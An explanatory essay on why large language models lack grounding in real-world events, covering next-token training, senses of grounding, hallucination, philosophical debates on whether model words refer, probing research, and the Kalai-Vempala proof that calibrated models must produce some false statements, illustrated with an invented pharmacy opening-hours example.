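# Why large language models lack grounding in real-world events, and what this does to the reliability of dialogue

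## How a language model produces a reply, and what grounding means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes the probability of each piece of text that could come next. A chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer people. People ask it about things outside any text, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, who won last night's election, or whether a shop is open. "Grounding" is the general term for whatever connects words to such things. Researchers use the term for several kinds of connection, and a reply can have one kind without the others.

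### Tokens and the probability of a reply

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a whole word or part of one. For example, "learning" can be a single token or be split into "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Splitting text this way can contribute to errors. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. This is partly because the word can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters. A related model that spelled the word out before answering counted correctly.

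Write $x$ for the input, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the reply, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the very many numbers that training adjusts. The probability of the whole reply is then a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1};\theta)$$

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the input and the tokens already in the reply. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes generation as a loop in which the system predicts a token, appends it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. The simplest rule is to choose the most likely token at every step. Chat systems often choose at random according to the probabilities instead, which is one reason the same question can get two different answers.

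Kalai and colleagues explain false answers statistically, by what training fits the next-word probabilities to, rather than by the word-by-word procedure itself. They point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be broken into next-word probabilities, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### What training measures

Pretraining, the first stage, starts from random weights and a very large body of text. At each position in each document the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise it. For $N$ documents, with $x^{(i)}_j$ the $j$-th token of document $i$, the quantity to minimise is

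$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log \pi\big(x^{(i)}_j \mid x^{(i)}_1,\dots,x^{(i)}_{j-1};\theta\big)$$

A token adds almost nothing to this loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if the model gave it a low probability. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives the same expression by comparing the model's distribution with a target that puts all its weight on the next token in the document. The formula therefore contains only tokens from documents and the model's probabilities for them. The loss is calculated the same way whether a sentence is true, false, out of date or from a novel. Perplexity, the usual score for a model at this stage, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it too compares the model only with text.

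Pretraining still teaches a model a great deal about the world, because the people who wrote the documents were often describing it, mostly accurately. A model that predicts their sentences well will reproduce many truths. But pretraining connects the model to the world only through these documents, so the connection doesn't extend to anything they leave out.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using far less data than pretraining. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, published the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining took up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 150 to 200 billion tokens of selected material and long documents. Post-training used about 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure, according to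 *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

In the standard method that Zeng and colleagues describe, the model first learns to imitate example answers by experts. Human labellers then compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to score replies as the labellers would, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The Olmo 3 team trained its model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, then used reinforcement learning on tasks including mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

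Facts can enter here in a way they cannot in pretraining, because a labeller can look something up and prefer the true reply to the false one. Zeng and colleagues describe the feedback as carrying expert judgments of accuracy. But each judgment concerns a question somebody posed during training, and an ordinary chat afterwards does not change the weights.

### A question about a pharmacy

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant at 5:20 on a Wednesday afternoon whether the pharmacy on Mill Street is open now. The assistant has no search tool. The model receives a string of tokens: the operator's standing instructions, the date and time if the operator's software inserts them, any earlier messages, and the question. It cannot see the street or phone the pharmacy. If the software has not inserted the time, the model also cannot determine what time "now" refers to.

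The figures below are made up, but the calculation follows the product formula. To keep the example short, each reply has three factors: the opening "Yes" or "No", the middle words taken together, and the hour.

| Reply | Factors | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is open until 6 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Yes, it is open until 8 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.09 |
| No, it closed at 5 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.01 |

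The remaining probability goes to other wordings, other hours, and replies such as "I can't check opening times". If this pharmacy shuts at 5 on Wednesdays, the true reply is fifteen times less likely than "until 6". The model is working normally, because its probabilities reflect how sentences about pharmacies tend to continue, perhaps with some influence from a page about this shop or about another Mill Street. They are not estimates of when this shop closes, so 0.15 does not mean a 15 per cent chance that it is open until 6.

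Suppose next that the training text included a directory page for this shop that read "open until 6", and that the owner cut the Wednesday hours a year later. When the model gave "6" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token was −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the page had listed "8", which had a probability of 0.3, the loss would have been about 1.20. Training lowers the loss by making "6" more likely after those words. The page was correct when someone wrote it, and the model learned it correctly, but a user who relies on the reply on a Wednesday can still arrive after the shop has closed.

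If the shop happens to close at 6, the same computation produces the same reply, and the reply is true. The user can't tell from the wording whether the reply is true or false.

An assistant with a search tool can add the shop's current listing to $x$, which changes the probabilities. How much this retrieval fixes the problem is a separate question.

### Three senses of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière identify five meanings of "grounding" in the literature. Two concern links within a system or a language, either between a concept and the sights and movements that go with it or between a word and other words. The other three bear directly on whether a person can rely on a conversation.

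Referential grounding is the link between a word, or a state inside a system, and the thing in the world it is about. The word "Paris" is linked in this way to a city, and so is a map of Paris. Researchers disagree about whether the words of a model trained on text have this link in their own right or only through their readers.

A statement is factually grounded when it depends on evidence that it is true, such as a record, a document or a sensor reading. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a close relative of this "epistemic grounding" and give the example of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that searched a store of rules and facts before suggesting a diagnosis. They note a proposal to treat a model's weights as such a store. The pharmacy example needs a stricter sense, in which a reply is grounded only if changing the shop's listing from 6 to 5 would also change the reply, which would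 not happen if the reply came from the weights alone.

Conversational grounding is how speakers establish that they understand each other. The classic account is Clark and Brennan (1991), *Grounding in Communication*. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he confirms. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it. Speakers try to reach a mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. What they establish this way becomes part of their common ground, which is the knowledge they know they share.

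The pharmacy question shows that a reply can have one of these kinds of grounding without the others. For the user, "The pharmacy on Mill Street is open until 6" clearly refers to one particular shop, but the assistant has no evidence for the hour. If the assistant is given the shop's listing, the hour may be correct and well supported. But perhaps the user wants to collect a prescription, and the dispensing counter closes an hour before the shop does. Then the two have misunderstood each other even though the assistant answered from good evidence. In a third case, the assistant asks whether the user means the shop by the station and whether they are collecting a prescription, and the user says yes to both. If the assistant then gives a closing time without evidence, that conversation would probably still feel the most trustworthy of the three.

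A model's general ability does not guarantee that it converses well. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, remarks that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, solves extremely hard problems yet has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is his judgment, not a measurement, and he presents it alongside mostly negative feedback from users.

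### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model produces. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the term's meaning has changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In automatic summarising, it later covered anything the document did not support, even if true. People now use it for false claims of any sort.

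A language model can contradict the text it was given or contradict facts about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the first a "faithfulness hallucination" and the second a "factuality hallucination". Liu and colleagues give an example of the first, in which a news article says a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it exceeded them. Anyone who has the article can catch that error. An example of the second is a model that, when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. Nothing in the question exposes the mistake.

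A reply can be faithful to its source or true without being both. Suppose the user pastes in a two-year-old notice that lists a shop's Wednesday closing time as 5, but the shop now closes at 4. A reply of "6" contradicts the notice. A reply of "5" is faithful to the notice but false. If the model ignored the notice and produced "4" by luck, the reply would be true but unfaithful.

Researchers disagree about whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark *HalluLens*, give the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris. They do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. They draw the distinction because the remedies differ. An outdated answer can be corrected with newer information,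 while preventing a fabricated one requires a model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. This distinction is useful to people repairing a model. For users, a broader definition that includes outdated answers works better, because the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy do the same harm whether they came from an old directory or were made up.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the word should specify the world that determines what is true, the part of it the model had access to, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. For the pharmacy question, the world is Mill Street at 5:20 on that Wednesday, and a model without tools has no access to it.

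### Ability and error in late 2026

As of late 2026, language models have proved major theorems and can carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still assert false things. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several repeated the misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published on the claims. In September 2026, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67 per cent of questions correctly. The rest were a mix of wrong answers and refusals, so the model gave false answers to at most a third of the questions. Artificial Analysis notes that most models' overall scores fell in October only because it dropped questions that had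 become too easy.

A model can prove theorems and still make these errors because a proof can be checked from its text alone. Each line follows from earlier lines and from axioms by fixed rules, and a proof checker is a program that tests every step mechanically. The model or the checker can find a bad step in the text, and the model can try again. Much software work can be checked in a similar way, by running tests on the machine. A closing time can't be checked like this. "Until 6", "until 8" and "closed at 5" are all good English and all fit the conversation, so further reasoning over the same tokens can at best improve the guess. Someone or something has to report the actual time from Mill Street.

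## Whether words learned from text refer to the world

When a neighbour mentions the pharmacy on Mill Street, the words are about a shop that the neighbour has probably walked past. A language model can produce the same words after processing only text. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's words are also about the shop or are only marks until somebody reads them. The dispute is older than language models, and it begins with an argument that no amount of text could be enough to make words refer to the world.

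### The case that text is not enough

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad discusses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Such programs were then a leading approach to artificial intelligence. Given "all horses are animals" and "Dobbin is a horse", such a program can output "Dobbin is an animal", and it would make the same inference if "blick" replaced "horse" throughout. People can read the output as a statement about horses. Harnad asked how that meaning could belong to the program itself instead of depending on its readers.

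Harnad compared the program's situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up a string of characters leads only to more strings, never to the things they refer to. He thought a person might just manage to learn Chinese this way as a second language, since people have deciphered ancient languages by roughly the same method, drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thought that learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone was impossible, and that a purely symbolic program faces this harder task.

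Harnad considered attaching a camera to the program too simple an answer, because most of the problem is working out which objects the symbols refer to. In his proposal, internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye let a person tell one horse from another. Learned feature detectors, which keep only what separates horses from mules and donkeys, let the person call an animal a "horse". Once experience has fixed the meanings of some basic names, descriptions can introduce further words, so someone who knows "horse" and "young" can learn "foal" without seeing one.

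Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers adjusted during training, so they aren't symbol systems in Harnad's sense. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's worry still applies, because the closeness of two vectors is only a relation between vectors. They call the updated puzzle the vector grounding problem: how can a model's vectors be about things in the world without a human reader to interpret them?

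The best-known argument that they can't is the octopus test, from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It may answer well, but it has never connected the signal "coconut" with any object, so it couldn't pick out the coconut from a pile of things on the beach. The reasoning behind the story runs as follows:

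1. Text supplies a learner only with form, the observable marks or signals of a language.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as an object or what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Patterns among forms do not determine that relation.
4. So a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. This prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their own version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. But the four steps don't depend on the prediction. Without it, the argument's conclusion is that even a perfect reply would mean nothing in itself, and no further success in conversation could refute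 that.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare how people and models get from a question to a claim about the world. A person can read and interpret texts, and can also observe the world directly. A model uses its trained weights to turn a prompt into a string of tokens, which a human reader then interprets, and no step involves experience of the world. On their account, a model learns that "Paris", "capital" and "France" occur together in what people write, which is a pattern in human descriptions of the world and not in the world itself. They conclude that models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it, by using text whose writers had already connected the words to things.

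This accurately describes pretraining, but it is less clear that the model's words therefore don't refer. Most people have never been near most of the things they talk about. Floridi and his co-authors' benchmark for a good answer, the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, also relies on reading rather than observation. If reading can enable someone who has never left Ohio to talk about Paris, the sceptic needs to explain why it can't do the same for a model.

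### Borrowed names and the roles of words

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an example about the mathematician Peano. Ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. His message refers to Peano, and is false because Gödel proved the theorem, whereas the ants' pattern doesn't refer to anyone.

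Now suppose that Luke has never met Peano and had never heard of him until he read one short article containing only that false claim. His one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, but his message is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this view, a word refers to a thing because of the history that connects a community's use of the word to that thing, and a speaker can join the community without knowing much about the thing. Putnam's example was a person who can't tell elms from beeches. If that person points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still means beeches when they use it.

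A model trained on Luke's article would have received the same text with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that a model's getting only form doesn't show that its words can't refer, because those forms have histories of use whether or not the model has access to them. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer, since that depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community. They call this a tricky question, but think the model's ordinary use of language is a reason to count it as one.

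*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model's words refer: for Kripke, borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as other people do. Luke presumably has that intention, but a model may have no intentions at all. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection and reject a stronger version of it, which says that a speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits the speaker's own beliefs. Luke's beliefs fit Gödel, yet he refers to Peano. Their reply doesn't rule out the weaker requirement that a speaker intend to follow other people's usage, and it is hard to say what inside a model would count as that intention.

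*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a word gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, rather than mainly from a relation to things outside language. This is known as conceptual role theory. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", although justice is not an object anyone can point at and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist. Reference also fails to fully explain words for ordinary objects. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of gummed paper, but they would accept a stamp that was made of glass, too small to see, or only online. Something is a stamp because somebody pays for it to have a letter delivered, so the word's meaning depends largely on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery.

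Models can plausibly learn such relations from text, because people's concepts shaped it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They accept that the octopus is missing something, such as what a coconut looks like, and that experience of the world would enrich a model's concepts, but they deny that what is missing is all there is to meaning. Floridi and colleagues reply that human concepts have their roles only because people perceive, act and answer to each other for what they say, so a model that reproduces the relations has only a semblance of meaning. This reply assumes that the roles of concepts depend on these activities, which is the point in dispute.

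Mandelkern and Linzen raise a more serious difficulty, which they take from Putnam. He imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. The inhabitants know no chemistry, and they connect their word "water" with rain, thirst and washing exactly as people on Earth once did. The relations between concepts are the same on both planets, but the two words refer to different liquids, so those relations don't always determine what a word refers to.

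The two replies therefore suit different words. Conceptual role works well for "open" and "closing time", because a model that has learned how these words relate can work out that a shop open until 6 is not open at 7. Conceptual role works badly for "the pharmacy on Mill Street", because many towns have a Mill Street and the same descriptions could fit several shops. The history of use accounts better for names.

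### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own answer on theories of how states of an animal's brain represent the animal's surroundings, and they set two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes. It must also have persisted, through evolution or learning, because it carried that information. Neither condition requires a model to have intentions or to belong to a community of speakers.

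The second condition allows for mistakes. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, which explains why hearts still exist. For the same sort of reason, some cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented the scene. Without that function, the cell's firing would only be imperfectly correlated with edges, and firing without an edge would not count as an error.

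On this account, language models meet the first condition indirectly. People who have stood in rainstorms write about rain, and training on their writing shapes the model's internal states. Most people likewise know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their words still refer to it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. When human labellers prefer accurate answers, training strengthens the internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.

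They make a more tentative case for pretraining. Because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, keeping track of the situation behind the words is a more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences, so training should favour it. They expect this to happen only in limited domains. Their view also implies that images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which depends on whether training selected the internal states for tracking the world.

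Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model borrows its connection to the world from its human raters. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so selection depends on the flies themselves, whereas a model's states persist because raters approve of its output. A child also learns "cat" partly from adults' corrections, but on Cojocariu's view the child has already met cats, and the word attaches to that existing connection.

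The objection matters for reliability even if it fails as an objection to reference. A labeller who wrongly believes that a shop closes at 6 will reward the answer "6". Training on labellers' judgments favours answers that match their beliefs, which agree with the facts only as far as the labellers are well informed or look things up. The objection is weaker where a program checks the result, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on code. Success then depends on what happens when the code runs, although people still have to write the tests.

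Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of this but thinks the debate oversimplifies reference as a word hooking onto an object. Nobody can inspect this connection in another person's head. People judge that someone is talking about Paris from how the person continues the conversation, for example by distinguishing Paris, France from Paris, Texas, accepting corrections and returning to the same topic later. What makes this possible is what Rhee calls a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses.

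People build these profiles partly from perception and their own past. On Rhee's account, a model has only the part that leaves traces in language, which training turns into numerical relations spread across the weights. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human practice and falls short of human reference. This plausibly describes how a model can distinguish two cities with the same name. But a detailed, stable profile can still contain a mistake. An assistant could distinguish the Mill Street shop from every other pharmacy in town, describe it consistently through a long conversation, and have the wrong closing time throughout.

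### What researchers find inside models

Researchers still disagree about these arguments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that thought experiments alone won't settle the question and that doing so requires studying models' internal states.

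A common method is the probe, a small separate program that tries to read a fact from the numbers inside a model. Let $h$ be the vector inside the model when it processes the name of a city. The simplest probe estimates the city's coordinates as

$$\hat{c}=Wh+b$$

where the researcher chooses the numbers in $W$ and $b$ to fit a set of cities whose locations are known. The researcher then tries the probe on other cities. If the estimates are good there too, the vectors must contain information about location, because the probe had no other source for it.

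Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study in which Liétard and colleagues probed several language models for the GPS coordinates of cities and countries, and for whether two countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, though none had received a map, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Text alone preserves a good deal of geography because people write about neighbouring places together and mention rivers, roads and borders.

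Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested models on space and colour by giving them a few examples and asking about new cases. For space, they made small grids of text characters and labelled the position of one special character with words such as "left" or "northeast". GPT-3, the largest model in the study, extended the labels to grids and directions missing from the examples, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but smaller models could not. For colour, they paired names with the codes that screens use, so that "red" went with 255, 0, 0, and then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well on this task too. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a similar match between the vectors for colour words and a colour space built to reflect how different any two colours look to people.

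These results come from models of 2020 and earlier, which have long been surpassed, but they are interesting because those models had learned from text alone. They also show a limit of learning from text. Rotating a map leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so those distances can't show which way is north. In Patel and Pavlick's experiments, the models had already learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another, and the examples in the prompt tied those relations to particular directions and colours.

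Other research compares text models with models that process images. If a text model places "cat" near "dog" and far from "lorry", and an image model does the same with photographs, the two have arranged those things in a similar way. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models and found broadly similar arrangements. This suggests that descriptions and photographs preserve some of the same structure, as one would expect if both come from the same world.

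Models that learn from text match human perception only in part. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Grand and colleagues (2022) in which word vectors reproduced graded scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous. They also cite two studies, from 2016 and 2021, in which models that learned from both images and text matched human judgments better than models that learned from text alone. So the text-only models missed some of what people know about how things look.

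A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model might not use it. Experiments with the board game Othello tested whether one model did. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict moves from written records of games, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. They found an encoding of the board's state inside the model. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then located directions in the model's vectors that correspond to a square being "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the encoding was helping to produce the predictions.

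This is the strongest evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim about pretraining, since the internal states both track something beyond the text and affect the output. They are careful about how far the evidence extends. Othello has fixed rules and a small board, and a record of the moves completely determines the position, whereas text about a town does not fully determine what the town is like. A sceptic can also accept all these results and still argue, as Floridi and colleagues do, that any such tracking depends on connections that human writers made first.

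The timing of the evidence matters as much to someone relying on a model's answers. The Othello model updates its representation of the board with each move because every move appears in its input. A probe for a shop's location would recover the location given in the training text, and nothing inside the model would change if the shop later moved across town.

### A sentence about Paris can still be false

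Even if the defenders of reference are right, and "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris, the output may still be wrong about the city. Luke's message, for example, is false only if "Peano" refers to Peano. If a model trained on the same article produces the same sentence, that sentence is a meaningful falsehood on Mandelkern and Linzen's view. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that occasional hallucinations don't undo reference. A state can have the function of tracking something and still fail to track it, as an edge detector can.

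The notation that Floridi and colleagues use makes the separation exact. Let $W$ now stand for the set of all the ways the world might be, and $w^*$ for the way it actually is. A claim $P$ is the set of possible worlds in which it holds, so

$$P \text{ is true} \iff w^* \in P$$

For the reply "the pharmacy on Mill Street is open until 6 today", $P$ contains every world in which that pharmacy is open until 6 on that day. Reference helps determine which worlds are in $P$, since a different Mill Street would give a different set. Whether the actual world is in $P$ depends on the pharmacy's actual hours that day.

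A false reply can mislead a user even if the sceptical view is right and the words refer to nothing until somebody reads them. A user who reads "open until 6" supplies the reference, forms a false belief about a real pharmacy, and walks there after it has closed at 5.

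## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Some of a model's false statements come straight from its training text, such as the directory page with the Mill Street pharmacy's old hours or any page whose writer was mistaken. But a model trained only on true text can still make false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this for a large class of facts and showed how to estimate the error rate by counting facts in the training text.

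The proof assumes conditions that are easier for the model than real life. The world never changes, the training documents contain no errors, and each document states at most one fact. The model generates statements without being asked any questions, misleading or otherwise, and the proof concerns how many of those statements are false.

### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is systematic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen those two together. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read that fact can't work it out from other sentences. Birthdays are also arbitrary, since reading a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's. When Kalai and colleagues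 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Many everyday facts fall between arbitrary and predictable. A pharmacy's closing time is partly guessable, because most shops close at one of a few usual hours. The theorem is about facts at the arbitrary end of this range.

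### Counting the facts that appear once

Suppose the training text consists of $N$ statements, each drawn at random from a larger source, such as everything people write about birthdays. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn from the source does not appear in the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it using only the training text, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the number of statements that occur exactly once in the training text, divided by $N$.

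In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 birthday statements, 800 repeat the birthdays of famous people, and the other 200 each concern somebody who appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 200/1,000, or 20 per cent, so about one in five further birthday statements from the same source should be new.

This works because taking a random statement out of the pile and looking for a copy among the remaining 999 is almost the same as drawing a new statement and checking whether the pile already contains it. In the first case, the chance of finding no copy is exactly 200 in 1,000.

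Kalai and Vempala give reasons to think that many facts appear only once in training text, even when the text is as large as the web. Developers try to remove duplicates from it. In many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once also stays constant as the collection grows. And the web holds many unremarkable facts, such as those in the minutes of public meetings, that nobody has had reason to repeat.

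### From missing facts to false statements

Calibration links missing mass to error. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to a model that generates statements. They group statements by the probability the model assigns them, and the model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of the model's output as it does of the source.

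In the birthday example, suppose the missing 20 per cent of statements concern 100 people. Each person has 365 possible birthdays, which gives 36,500 possible statements. Only 100 of these are true, and nothing in the training text distinguishes them from the rest. A model that spreads 20 per cent of its output evenly over all 36,500 is perfectly calibrated on this group, because 20 per cent of the source's statements are also about these people. But the source's statements about them are all true, while 364 out of every 365 that the model generates about them are false. Nearly 20 per cent of all the model's birthday statements are therefore false, although it was trained only on true ones.

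Pretraining favours a model that reserves some probability for unseen birthdays, because a model that gave them none would incur an infinite loss the first time a new one turned up. Kalai and Vempala point out that a phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", although most complete sentences composed this way about real people's lunches would be false. Such predictions become a problem when someone reads them as statements of fact.

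Write $\text{err}$ for the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\hat M$ for the share of training statements that occur exactly once. The theorem, in its simplest form, is that with probability at least $1-\eta$

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\hat M-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{N}}$$

$\text{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for a calibrated model. The number $s$ measures how heavily falsehoods outnumber truths, with at most $e^{-s}$ true statements for each false one. The last term allows for chance variation in the sample. At 95 per cent confidence, it is about 0.17 for 1,000 statements and 0.005 for a million. For the small sample above, 20 per cent is a sensible estimate, but the theorem guarantees little. With a million statements and the same proportion of one-off facts, the guarantee is close to 20 per cent, as long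 as falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.

The proof uses calibration to show that the model produces unseen statements at a rate close to the missing mass. Very few of these could be true by luck, and the rest are false. This is because true statements are rare among the unseen ones, and the theorem assumes that each unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate, because a program that memorises the training facts and spreads the estimated missing mass evenly over everything else is almost perfectly calibrated and has an error rate of at most $\hat M$.

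The theorem predicts different error rates for different kinds of facts. If half of all posts about lunches state something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should get about half of its lunch statements wrong. Few references to journal articles occur only once, because a reference usually appears on the authors' web pages, in several indexes and in other articles. Missing mass therefore can't explain why early chatbots invented so many references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

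### Recognising a valid statement

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, reaches the same result with a more general argument that also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. It shows that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling them from false ones.

Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible but false ones, with $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of statements in each. Each statement in the "Is-It-Valid" test has an equal chance of being valid or false. Valid statements are drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training source, and false ones are picked at random from $\mathcal E$. The task is to label each statement valid or false.

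Any language model can take this test. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, and false otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each false statement would have if all of them were equally likely. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test statements that this rule labels wrongly. Then for any model

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

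The fraction $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements above the threshold and the share of the training source made up of those same statements.

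The proof treats the two possible labelling mistakes separately:

- **A false statement labelled valid.** The test draws any given false statement with probability $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$. The model generates this one with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, which is more than twice as much. Such statements therefore contribute at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
- **A valid statement labelled false.** Suppose that statements below the threshold make up 20 per cent of the training source. All of these are valid, and they add 10 per cent to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The model must also devote about 20 per cent of its output to statements below the threshold, give or take $\delta$. Valid statements can use up very little of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, and together they come to at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. The rest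 of the 20 per cent is false.

Adding the two contributions gives the bound. One-off facts affect the bound through $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Suppose the rule labels $k$ of the 365 dates valid for a person whose birthday the training text never gave. It rejects the true date with probability $(365-k)/365$ and accepts a random wrong date with probability $k/365$. The two probabilities add up to 1, and each case makes up half of the test, so the rule is wrong half the time whatever $k$ is. If such people account for 20 per cent of the source, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at least about 0.1, and doubling it gives the earlier figure of 20 per cent.

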